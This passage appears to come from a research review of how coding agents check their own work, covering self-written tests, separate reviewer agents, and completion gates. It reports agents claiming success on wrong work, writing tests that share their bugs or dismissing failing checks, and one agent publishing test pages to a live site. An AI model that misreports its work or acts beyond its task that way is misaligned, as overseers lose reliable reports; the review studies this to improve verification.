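None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the intervals do not rule out real losses. Kimi's interval runs from 32 fewer solved tasks to six more, and both models that stopped writing tests solved fewer tasks. In the 373 tasks where DeepSeek dropped its test files, it newly failed 49 and newly solved 28. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time, but this group of tasks was singled out after the results were known. In the 54 tasks where DeepSeek wrote no test file either time, it solved eight more, which suggests that chance affected the results considerably.

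GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359 even though its results changed on 54 tasks, 27 from failure to success and 27 from success to failure. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions, and some of the repeat runs used a slightly newer version of the harness.

The main limitation is that every agent could still run the project's existing tests and check its work from the command line. The experiment therefore compares agents that write test files with agents that check in other ways, and can't show what would happen if agents didn't check at all.

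### Why does an instruction change so little?

These small effects need not conflict with the large gains that Luo and colleagues' agents made after their first complete solutions. Those agents checked their work nearly every time without being told to, and an instruction to verify can only help with what those checks would have missed.

An invented example shows how little that may be. Suppose an agent's usual checks expose 60 of 100 errors, and the tests it writes when told to verify would also expose 60 on their own. If the two sets of checks were unrelated, the new tests would expose 24 of the 40 errors that the usual checks missed. But the same agent writes both, with the same idea of what might go wrong, so the usual checks would perhaps catch 56 of the 60 errors that the new tests expose. That leaves four new ones, and if the agent repairs half of them, it fixes two more errors out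 of 100 because of the instruction.

Instructions may also change how agents check their work more than how much they check it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared the same models in two harnesses. SWE-agent's instructions were about 350 characters long, while OpenHands' were 5,602 and laid out a detailed workflow. Agents wrote more scripts to reproduce bugs in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands, but they did nearly the same amount of validation, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. The harnesses also differ in their tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions.

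*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) studied the files of standing instructions that developers keep in a project for agents to read. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it, using narrower tests instead. This pattern comes from only a few tasks. Across all three projects, the files made no measurable difference to success for Claude Code or Codex, but with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a large effect.

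Instructions do sometimes increase testing. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that four agents ran more tests when a project had a file of instructions for agents. Costs rose by about 20%, but the success rate didn't change significantly. It rose by 2.4 points on average with files written by developers and fell by 0.5 to 2 points with files written by models. The files covered much more than testing, so testing accounts for only part of the extra cost.

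Correlations between checking and success are weak evidence of whether checking works. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found that agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.50). However, one of these agents solved 78% of its tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. Among the six models Chen and colleagues studied, models that often wrote tests solved fewer tasks. Both studies compared different models, and a stronger model may write better code and also have different testing habits.

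Task difficulty can also distort comparisons between failed and successful runs. Chen and colleagues found that agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.8), perhaps because hard tasks take more attempts. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were 10% longer.

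### Does it help to name a method?

Instead of leaving the agent to decide how to test, a user might name a technique. In *agentic testing* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for Zstd, a file compression format. Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt, most of which named a testing technique or tool, along with four longer guides to testing. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and counted a run as correct if the program passed every hidden test.

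The version with no instruction about testing did better than average, and no other version clearly beat it. Telling the agent to "make no mistakes" had no detectable effect on its behaviour.

Agents mostly used the named techniques superficially. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test before writing the code that makes it pass. Agents told to work this way wrote twice as many tests. In 67 of 160 runs, they had a failing test before they wrote much of the program, compared with none of the runs without the instruction. But they produced correct programs less often than average, and many of their tests covered only easy cases. In several versions of the experiment, agents forgot to reverse the order of some data, then tested their programs on data that reads the same in both directions, so the tests passed.

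The techniques can work when agents apply them well. When Luu asked for tests with random inputs, agents mostly generated invalid files that the program rejected at once. They generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of the 160 runs, but they found real bugs in half of those runs.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) also tried test-driven development, using a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Telling the agent to work this way left the number of solved tasks at 31, but the share of previously passing tests that it broke rose from 6.1% to 9.9%. Adding a list of which tests relate to which files cut that share to 1.8%, with 29 tasks solved. The paper concludes that agents need to know which tests to run more than they need a procedure.

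That conclusion may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. By a count from the published results, four tasks account for 683 of the 799 tests that the agent broke when told to use test-driven development. With the list of tests, the agent submitted no change on those four tasks, so it couldn't break anything there. A third of the changes it did submit broke at least one test, with or without the list.

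Building the whole process around tests can produce much larger gains. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a simple agent built 20 web applications, and its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 87.3% when the harness organised the work around tests and gave the agent feedback from them. But in other runs, wrong test verdicts led the agent to make unnecessary repairs, which used up its feedback rounds before it reached the real defects.

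### Does it help to reproduce the bug first?

Programmers often begin a bug fix by writing a reproduction test, which fails because of the bug, and then change the program until the test passes. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better reproduction tests help an agent. The researchers gave 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified to GPT-5.4 running in mini-SWE-agent. The agent normally writes its own reproduction test, but they replaced that step with tests from three specialised tools.

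They then judged each test by running it on the program with the project's real fix applied. A test that correctly reproduces the bug fails on the original program and passes on the fixed one, while a wrong test fails on both. The bracketed figures in the table compare each version with the ordinary agent on the same tasks.

| Source of the test | Solved, out of 100 | Solved when the test was right | Solved when the test was wrong |
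|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 74 | | |
| e-Otter++ | 71 | 34 of 50 (−1) | 37 of 50 (−2) |
| Issue2Test | 71 | 33 of 42 (0) | 38 of 58 (−3) |
| AssertFlip | 73 | 56 of 70 (+2) | 17 of 30 (−3) |

A wrong test can lead the agent to work towards a result that even the correct fix wouldn't produce. Correct tests may have helped so little because each covered only one part of the problem. In one task, the administration pages of the web framework Django showed Chinese characters as codes. The bug affected both an editable form and a read-only page, but the test covered only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted its work with the read-only page still broken.

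These differences of one to three tasks in 100 could easily be chance, because GPT-5.2's result changed on about 11% of tasks between Chen and colleagues' two sets of runs. The experiment also doesn't show that reproducing a bug is useless, because the ordinary agent reproduced bugs too.

Guo and colleagues had more success when they used the tests to investigate the bug. Their SWE-Doctor agent writes a test for each requirement in the bug report, runs the tests in a debugger to see where the program goes wrong, and uses what it finds to write the fix. It also checks for missing requirements before it submits. Across five models, it solved an average of 59.4% of the Python bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more than two simpler agents did. Removing either the multiple tests or the debugging lowered its success rate.

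### Which checks did an automated search keep?

*Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for improvements to a harness. A language model reads failed runs and proposes changes, some of which are checks. The system tries the changes on a few development tasks and keeps those that meet its criteria for improvement. The table shows some of the checks it tried.

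| Work | Check | Evidence used | Result in development | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about agents' trajectories | Compare each note with its source when writing it | Source records | Repaired 17 of 18 notes | Yes |
| Same | Review every final answer | Source records | Fixed 5 answers, broke 9 | No |
| Same | Review only answers about counts and states | Source records | Fixed 6, broke 4 | No |
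| Questions about long conversations | Check claims when combining partial answers | Retrieved passages | Best of three versions | Yes |
| Same | Review every final answer | Retrieved passages | Improved 2, worsened 6 | No |
| Command-line tasks | Write and grade a check for each requirement | The agent's own checks | Gains on two tasks, losses elsewhere | No |

When agents graded their own checks, the checks shared the program's errors. Agents used the program's own formula to calculate the expected result, or dismissed a failing check as a fault in the test. According to the search's notes, an agent cannot grade the tests meant to break its own work.

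But outside records were not enough to make a check useful. The review of every answer about trajectories used the original records and still made the results worse. By a rough calculation from the published scores, only about 36 of the 120 answers were right before the review. It made about a quarter of those wrong and corrected only 6% of the wrong answers. The checks that the search kept in these two kinds of work examined notes and partial answers before the agent used them, rather than reopening every finished answer.

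So few answers were fixed or broken that chance could explain either unfavourable result. The reviews ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better. The evidence is better for two of the checks that Vestrum kept, because Parashar and colleagues switched them off in the final tests. Without one, accuracy on questions about conversations fell from 75.1% to 73.2%. Without the other, which replays recorded observations against each proposed rule, the average score in games where the agent has to work out hidden rules fell from 70.8 to 64.1. Scores fell in all three repeats of both tests, and the checks accounted for about half of Vestrum's improvement over the original harness.

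The search kept at least one check that had not proved useful. On command-line repair tasks, it kept a rule that blocks the agent's first change to a file until the agent has written down what must stay true and prepared a test. During development, the rule never blocked a change because the agent's other instructions already told it to do both.

A developer's informal experiments also suggest that adding verification steps can make results worse. Krzysztof Dudek's *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job* describes seven experiments on making Claude Code follow a project's rules and 18 on improving a prompt. In the first set, every version that added a verification step for each rule scored below the best version. The worst scored 1.4 out of 10, while giving no special instruction scored 1.82. In the second set, compulsory checks had no effect or made results worse. Telling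 the agent that the rules were "constraints, not suggestions" worked much better. Dudek doesn't give the number of runs behind each score, so a difference as small as 0.4 could be noise.

### What does extra checking cost?

A test adds to token use beyond the step that runs it, because its code and output usually stay in the text that the model reads at every later step. When Kimi K2 Thinking stopped writing test files, it made 35% fewer model calls, with 27.5% less input per call on average, which roughly halved its total input tokens.

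The tests were worth the money only if they, rather than chance, produced the additional solved tasks. If they did, Kimi and DeepSeek each used about 12 million input tokens per additional task, 11 or 12 times their average for a solved task. A company might pay for that many tokens to avoid a serious bug in its payment system, but probably not to fix a misaligned button.

In one of Vestrum's development trials, a second agent reviewed the finished program by writing tests designed to break it. This improved results on two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. The harness that Vestrum chose for command-line tasks cost only 3% more than the original and passed 70.3% of the hidden checks, up from 63.7%.

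Luu's agents also spent much more when told to audit their finished code. In 151 of 160 runs, the agent reported finding a problem and changed the program. This instruction had the best results of any version at the higher effort level, but did worse than average at medium effort. Across both levels, it did about as well as no instruction.

Agents can use less computation by reconsidering only doubtful steps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues estimated uncertainty at each step and had the agent try again when confidence was low. This raised success rates by up to 15.6 percentage points across three models, but runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. The savings depend on whether the uncertainty estimates pick out the right steps. When Kaddour and colleagues simply asked models how likely their finished code was to work, the answers barely distinguished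 successes from failures.

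## Does a separate checker catch more than the agent that did the work?

Developers who don't trust an agent to check its own work can have a second agent check it. OpenAI already provides a plugin that lets Claude Code call Codex to review its code, according to *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026).

A separate checker usually catches some errors that the first agent missed, and can do so at little extra cost. What it catches probably depends more on the evidence it can gather than on which company made the checker. It still misses many errors, partly because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

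### Three kinds of independence

A checker can be independent of the agent in three ways. It can start in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the agent did the work and explained its choices. It can be a different model, with different knowledge and tendencies. Or it can use a different source of evidence, such as a measurement or a result worked out from the original request.

A separate checker can miss an agent's error if it reads only the agent's report. For example, if an agent reports March's sales but has added up February's file by mistake, neither a fresh copy of the same model nor another company's model will see anything wrong in the report. Either would find the mistake by checking the total against the March file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that, in code review, a reviewer with a separate context may still repeat the author's assumptions,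 and that "independence comes from the evidence path and the task".

Most experiments change two or three of these things at once. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* tested seven programming models on tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. When an agent finished, a critic (always Qwen3.7-Plus) started in a fresh context with the task description and the agent's changes. The critic could run its own checks in the agent's workspace but wasn't allowed to change the work, so the agent made any revisions itself.

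On average, the four versions of the critic raised success rates on Terminal-Bench by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13–25% more. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised success rates by 3.9 to 6.6 points and cost at most 4% more. Having the agent recheck its own work raised success rates by up to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but the versions with the largest gains cost about 1.5 times as much as an ordinary run.

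The critic's main advantage on SWE-bench Verified was therefore its lower price. Its average gain depends heavily on one model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from the critic and never more than six from checking itself. Without Kimi, the critic's average gain falls to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, while the best form of self-checking gains 6.7.

Two of the four versions also showed the critic the agent's full trajectory. These versions did better on Terminal-Bench and had mixed results on SWE-bench Verified, so seeing the agent's reasoning evidently doesn't always make a critic with a fresh context less effective. In a third test, on visual work such as games and interactive charts, human raters preferred the results when the critic saw only the changes.

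### A coder and a tester

Hamdi and colleagues separated coding from testing more strictly. They had found that agents' tests often contained the same error as their programs, so they split their SimpleAgent harness into a coder, which wrote the finite-element program, and a tester, which wrote tests from the task description.

The tester could run each compiled version of the program but couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation, so it couldn't copy its expected results from either. It kept its tests and reran them on each new version, although it could also rewrite or delete them. It sent the coder written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves. The coder could run its own program up to three times before handing over each version. Only the tester could approve the program for submission.

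Hamdi and colleagues measured consistency by estimating the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed. If c of the five attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of three attempts that contain only successes:

P(all three succeed) = c(c − 1)(c − 2)/60

A task that the agents solved four times out of five scores only 40%, so occasional failures lower the result sharply. The table gives the average over the 17 tasks. In the single-response rows, the model wrote the program in one go and couldn't run anything.

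| Set-up | Correct programs, out of 85 | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 70 | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 74 | 79.4% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 79 | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 75 | 84.7% |

One run with Fable as coder and Astra as tester shows how the tester can help. Fable had to write a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. It checked its first version against the known exact answer for a uniform deformation, and the two agreed to about ten decimal places. Astra tried other loads and other ways of dividing up the object, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After reading the feedback, Fable corrected the part of the program that calculates how the material's stiffness changes as it deforms, which left four failures.

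Astra then tested what happened when the whole boundary moved by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the formulas for movement within each small piece of the object. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the independent evaluation. The test that exposed the wrong derivative was a general consistency check, the type that agents relied on too heavily in the failed runs. It worked here because Astra added it to tests of specific cases.

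The comparison has a serious weakness because Hamdi and colleagues never ran Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent. The gains over single responses therefore include the benefit of running and revising code at all, which can be large. Claude Opus 5 working alone rose from 65.9% to 77.1% on the same measure when it moved from single responses to SimpleAgent.

Hamdi and colleagues also did not match the amount of computation. The 85 runs with Astra as coder cost $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 alone in SimpleAgent. But Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Astra, so the pair may not have used much more computation. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal budgets.

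The results don't clearly show that the tester's skill was responsible either. With Astra as tester, Fable produced one more correct program than it had in single responses, although its successes were more consistent. The better pairing used Fable as the tester, even though Fable had scored far below Astra at writing tests. The pairings differed by only four programs in 85, which could be chance.

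As testers, Fable also approved six wrong programs and Astra approved ten. All six of Fable's wrong approvals came from the two tasks that the pair did not solve every time, where it submitted a wrong program in six of ten attempts. If the coder and tester sometimes misunderstood the same thing, errors would likely cluster this way, but the published scores can't confirm that this happened.

### Working backwards from the code

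The checker can also be the same model with the request hidden from it. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RETRACE, a method for checking a patch (a proposed change to a program) that an agent has written in response to a bug report.

First, the model reads the bug report and the trajectory, but not the patch, and writes out the evidence, the reasoning and the intended fix. Next, it reads the patch and the trajectory, with the bug report removed, and describes the problem the patch seems to solve. It then compares this description with the real report and decides whether the two problems are the same, partly the same or different. If they don't match, it works out whether the reasoning or the code is at fault and sends the agent a plan for revising the patch.

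In a hypothetical case, a user reports that search ignores names with accents, and the agent's patch handles "é" but not "É". A reviewer who has just read the report may see code about accents and approve it. If the reviewer sees only the patch, they would describe the problem it fixes as "search fails on lower-case accented letters", and comparing that description with the report would show that the patch misses capitals.

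Li and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Verified to compare RETRACE with the ordinary agent and with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews the patch against the bug report.

| Model and harness | Ordinary agent | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 281 of 500 | 274 | 316 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 379 of 500 | 370 | 397 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 45 of 120 | 64 | 68 |
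| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 75 of 120 | 77 | 84 |

RETRACE solved the most tasks in every row. In the first two rows, ordinary review slightly reduced the number solved, so extra review effort alone can't explain RETRACE's gain. But in the third row, Self-Refine achieved 19 of the 23 extra solutions, so nearly any review would have helped there.

Hiding the bug report doesn't account for the whole improvement. On 120 tasks with GPT-5 mini in mini-SWE-agent, the agent solved 60 on its own, 68 with only the backward step, and 73 with the full method. It also solved 68 with only the forward step, in which the model reads the bug report as usual. Li and colleagues ran each version once, so differences of a few tasks may be noise. They also don't report how often the verdicts were right, so the method's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

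The method is also limited because the same model writes the patch and compares the two descriptions. It may repeat its original misreading of the bug report and conclude that the descriptions match.

### Does the checker need to be a different model?

A checker from another company may still miss the agent's mistakes, because models from different companies make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of results, from 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

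Some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models, so we should expect models to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed in their errors more than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

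Models also share errors when they make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Even so, a model may be an especially poor judge of its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that having a model from another family check the work often helps more than self-checking. As models get stronger, they become less useful for checking themselves and more useful for checking others. In further tests by Khullar and colleagues, models inflated their ratings mainly when judging their own earlier output, rather than output they believed another model had written.

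Two experiments tried to separate the effect of a different model from that of a fresh context, and their results suggest different conclusions. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, an agent built three services, and the researchers planted 46 faults in the finished programs. A verifier in a fresh context wrote tests that detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a verifier from another company brought no further improvement. The builder's programs were correct before the faults were planted, so the experiment measured how well the tests would catch a later mistake, not whether a verifier can correct the builder's misreading of the task.

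*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. All the reviewers in this table received the same request and material, but the first also had the conversation in which Claude wrote the material.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
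| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

A fresh session made no significant difference here. The small Gemini model found fewer errors than Claude. GPT-5.4 found the most errors but also raised more false alarms, and its overall score was not significantly better than Claude's in a fresh session.

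The case for a second model is stronger when there are two reviews. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (43%). These were among the best results for both kinds of pair, but across the repeated runs even the worst mixed pair (45%) beat the best Claude pair (43%). However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as a mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

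The two reviewers also overlapped more than chance would predict. In that mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had detected errors independently, about 24 errors would have been found by both, and together they would have found about 96. Instead, they shared 35 and found 85 together. As with Knight and Leveson's programmers, some errors were probably harder to spot than others.

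Song's numbers are rough. A program matched the reported problems to the planted errors and could give credit for naming the right line without identifying the fault. It also counted reports of real but unplanted errors as false alarms. All the material was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, which may have lowered its score. The records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output, so nobody can check them against it.

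### How checkers fail in teams of agents

Many systems give the checking to a dedicated agent, and this often fails because the agent checks too little. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. Three of the types concern checking and make up 23.5% of the failures: stopping too early (6.2%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), and checking but reaching the wrong verdict (9.1%).

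In one case, a team of agents wrote a chess program. The checking agent confirmed that the code compiled but didn't test whether the program followed the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised the success rate by 15.6%. The checking agent already had a separate role before this change but lacked useful evidence. These systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

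Newer models make the same kind of mistake. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied this taxonomy to agents investigating the causes of problems. Wrong verdicts appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, compared with 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has checked it incorrectly. More surprisingly, the successful runs show that an agent can often check badly and still succeed.

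A checker can also be right and have no effect. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "detection without consequence" as a failure, along with relying on another agent's unchecked agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an analysis of failed runs in which agents deliberated over several rounds, recommends preserving disagreement as well as checking evidence. Adding checkers and taking a vote can suppress disagreement. If two of three agents share a misunderstanding, they outvote the one that correctly objects.

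### Missed errors, false alarms and cost

A separate checker is worth having if the errors it catches matter more than the time it wastes and the correct work it spoils. Missed errors are the bigger concern when nobody else will look at the work. Even Song's best pair of reviews missed 43% of the planted errors, so clean reviews from both models would be weak evidence that a document had no errors.

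False alarms are a bigger concern when an agent acts on every complaint. In Song's experiment, about two thirds or more of the reported problems matched no planted error. Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of the 1,995 unmatched complaints by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, the reviewer seems to have dismissed a feature or tool associated with Claude as non-existent. An agent that trusted such a complaint might remove a correct instruction. Asking for more review can make this worse. When Claude reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation, it found fewer of the planted errors than in its first review, and a smaller share of its complaints matched one.

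False alarms do less harm when a person reads the review, because developers can ignore bad complaints. In a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that a code reviewer examines every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer is the same Codex model as the agent that writes the code. It worked much better when it could see the whole project than when it saw only the changes, which again suggests that access to evidence is very important. The reactions measure whether developers found the comments useful, not how many errors the reviewer missed.

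When no person reads the review, a harness can limit the damage by requiring the verifier to prove its claims. *Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes that the verifier send the builder only a reproducible counterexample, such as "pay, lose the connection, try again, and the customer is charged twice", and never repair the program or reveal its tests. The builder can run those steps and compare the result with the specification before it changes anything. The verifier can still be wrong about what should have happened, as it occasionally was in the experiment.

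## Does it help to block completion until a check has been run?

Finding a counterexample doesn't help if the agent can finish without addressing it. A completion gate is a rule in the harness that prevents the agent from finishing until it has run a specified check.

Blocking completion until a check has been run helps most when the check shows the agent new evidence about its finished work. In an experiment on designing mechanical parts, 96% of agents' claims of success were true when the agents had to see measurements of the part first, compared with 68% when they could skip them. Sending the agent back without new evidence brings smaller gains and can cost much more. The benefit also depends on the quality of the required check.

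### How a gate works

The check usually runs when the agent tries to stop, which the harness can recognize because the agent's message contains no tool request. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a user can attach a program to the "Stop" event to inspect the session and decide whether the agent may stop. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes such programs, called hooks, as more reliable than written rules because the harness runs them without relying on the agent to do so.

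A simple gate might then search the trajectory for evidence of a check, such as a test command. A stricter one would also require that the test passed and that the agent has changed nothing since. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that compares the agent's claim with its evidence and the current state of the task, but can't change the work. If the gate could repair the work, the repair would not be independently checked.

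When the evidence is missing, the harness sends the agent a refusal. In the experiment on mechanical parts, the refusal began, "Your DONE was not accepted yet: review the measurements above". The agent could then confirm that the part was right or send new code, which the harness would measure too.

### Measuring the part before claiming success

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues and colleagues had agents write code to build parts from written specifications. The parts included a washer, a stepped shaft and a flange with a ring of bolt holes. In each condition, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts. A program graded the parts by checking their exact geometry against 122 requirements, with a set tolerance for each dimension.

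In the condition without measurements, the model wrote its code in a single response and never saw the result. In the gated condition, the harness ran the code and reported the part's size, volume and centre of mass, along with the radius, position and length of every round feature. The report didn't include the target values or whether the part was correct, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the specification. If the agent claimed success in the same message as new code, the gate rejected the claim until the agent had seen that code's measurements.

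In another condition, the agent had access to the same measurements but there was no gate. In the last condition, the same model played a planner, a coder and a checker. Only the checker, which saw the same measurements as the gated agent, could approve the part.

| Condition | Correct parts, out of 156 | Claims of success that were true | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 100 | 64% (98 of 153) | 22 (14.1%) |
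| Measurements, no gate | 100 | 68% | 14 (9.0%) |
| Measurements and gate | 121 | 96% (121 of 126) | 5 (3.2%) |
| Planner, coder and checker | 96 | 96% (85 of 89) | 4 (2.6%) |

The silent failures in the table include only valid solid parts. Without measurements, agents made 55 false claims, and in 33 of those the code hadn't produced a valid part. Running the code would have exposed those 33, so agents' claims became more accurate in large part because obvious failures were caught. The other 22 were parts that looked finished but were wrong. With the gate, only five of these failures remained.

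The gate also led to more correct parts, because agents used the measurements to fix their mistakes. Of the 35 gated attempts that failed, 30 ended without the agent claiming success. The gated agents used four to five times as many tokens as those that wrote a single response.

### Was it the gate or the measurements?

Agents offered the measurements without the gate produced no more correct parts than agents offered none. An agent could send its code and claim success in the same message, which ended the run before it saw the measurements. The comparison therefore shows that agents often won't wait for evidence unless the harness makes them. It can't show whether refusing completion has any effect of its own, because the gate worked by making the agent see the measurements.

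The difference in silent failures (14 without the gate, 5 with it) could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The differences in true claims and correct parts are much less likely to be due to chance. However, Rodrigues and colleagues ran the ungated condition for Sonnet and Qwen three months after the gated one, and accessed Sonnet through a different provider. The other two models don't have this problem, and together they had 10 silent failures without the gate and three with it. Qwen's silent failures rose from none without the gate to two with it.

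Claims were about as reliable with the checker as with the gate, but the checker approved far fewer parts. It rejected 11 correct ones, and 53 of the 60 failed attempts never produced a valid part. The coder in this condition received the checker's comments instead of the measurements, which may explain why its code failed so often.

The main limitation is the small number of tasks. One of them, an L-shaped bracket, accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main conditions. Its specification is ambiguous because it describes a 60 mm by 40 mm base with an 8 mm wall that could stand on the base or beside it. Leaving that task out strengthens the result, with silent failures falling from 16 to two in 144 attempts.

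An engineer also judged 81 of the parts without seeing the program's verdicts. Outside the bracket task, the engineer disagreed with four of 62 verdicts, each time accepting a part that the program had rejected. The engineer did not write the specifications or the grading program but was a co-author of the study, so an outside expert would have been more convincing.

### Gates that only send the agent back

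Many gates come with no measurements of their effect. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* tested eight gates that block the agent's first attempt to finish and allow its second, whatever it does in between. For four of these gates, the table shows the percentage-point change in the average success rate of seven models on about 30 tasks from each benchmark.

| Message to the agent | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
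|---|---|---|
| Reread every change | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run what you changed and read the output | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| A verification pass found the task incomplete | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| The same, worded as a user's message and sent earlier if time was running out | +6.0 | +6.2 |

The most effective message, which the harness sent to every agent, said that a verification pass had found the agent's work incomplete, though no such pass had taken place. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after the version worded as a user's message, versus four to six after the request to reread. Because the false rejections also made runs much more expensive, the paper advises against making agents recheck their own work at completion.

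Agents receive the false message whether their work is right or wrong. They changed files after it in 86–96% of runs, although more than half of the work would have been right without any gate. Some of these changes may have been harmless new tests, but tests can also do damage. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi K2.7 Code tested a website deployment by publishing test pages to it. It left the pages there and failed the task, which it had passed in an ordinary run.

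### Enforcing a whole procedure

A gate at the end of a run can't undo a refund that the agent has already paid without checking eligibility. To prevent such a refund, the harness has to examine each tool call before it runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested simple programs that check a proposed change to an airline booking against the policy. These checks raised the success rate of a small, older model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%. Without them, a forbidden change went through with no error. Blocking the change alerted the agent to its mistake while it could still correct it.

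MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues, enforces the order of steps. One of its example rules comes from a travel manual and says to check the distance before any booking. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, in which this rule reads

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and W means the left side must stay true until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. The letters x and y stand for the start and end of the journey, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. An agent that tries to book too early gets a message containing the rule and the lookup it has to make first.

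An agent could satisfy this rule by checking the distance and then stopping. MENTOR therefore also records what the agent still has to do, and prevents it from finishing until the booking succeeds or the agent reaches a limit on tool calls.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as passed only if all five attempts complied with the manual. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%. On retail tasks, Haiku gained only three points. These tasks come from *MANTRA*, a benchmark the same researchers built, which may favour their way of writing rules. But on banking tasks from another team's benchmark, the open model Qwen3 rose from 37% to 80%.

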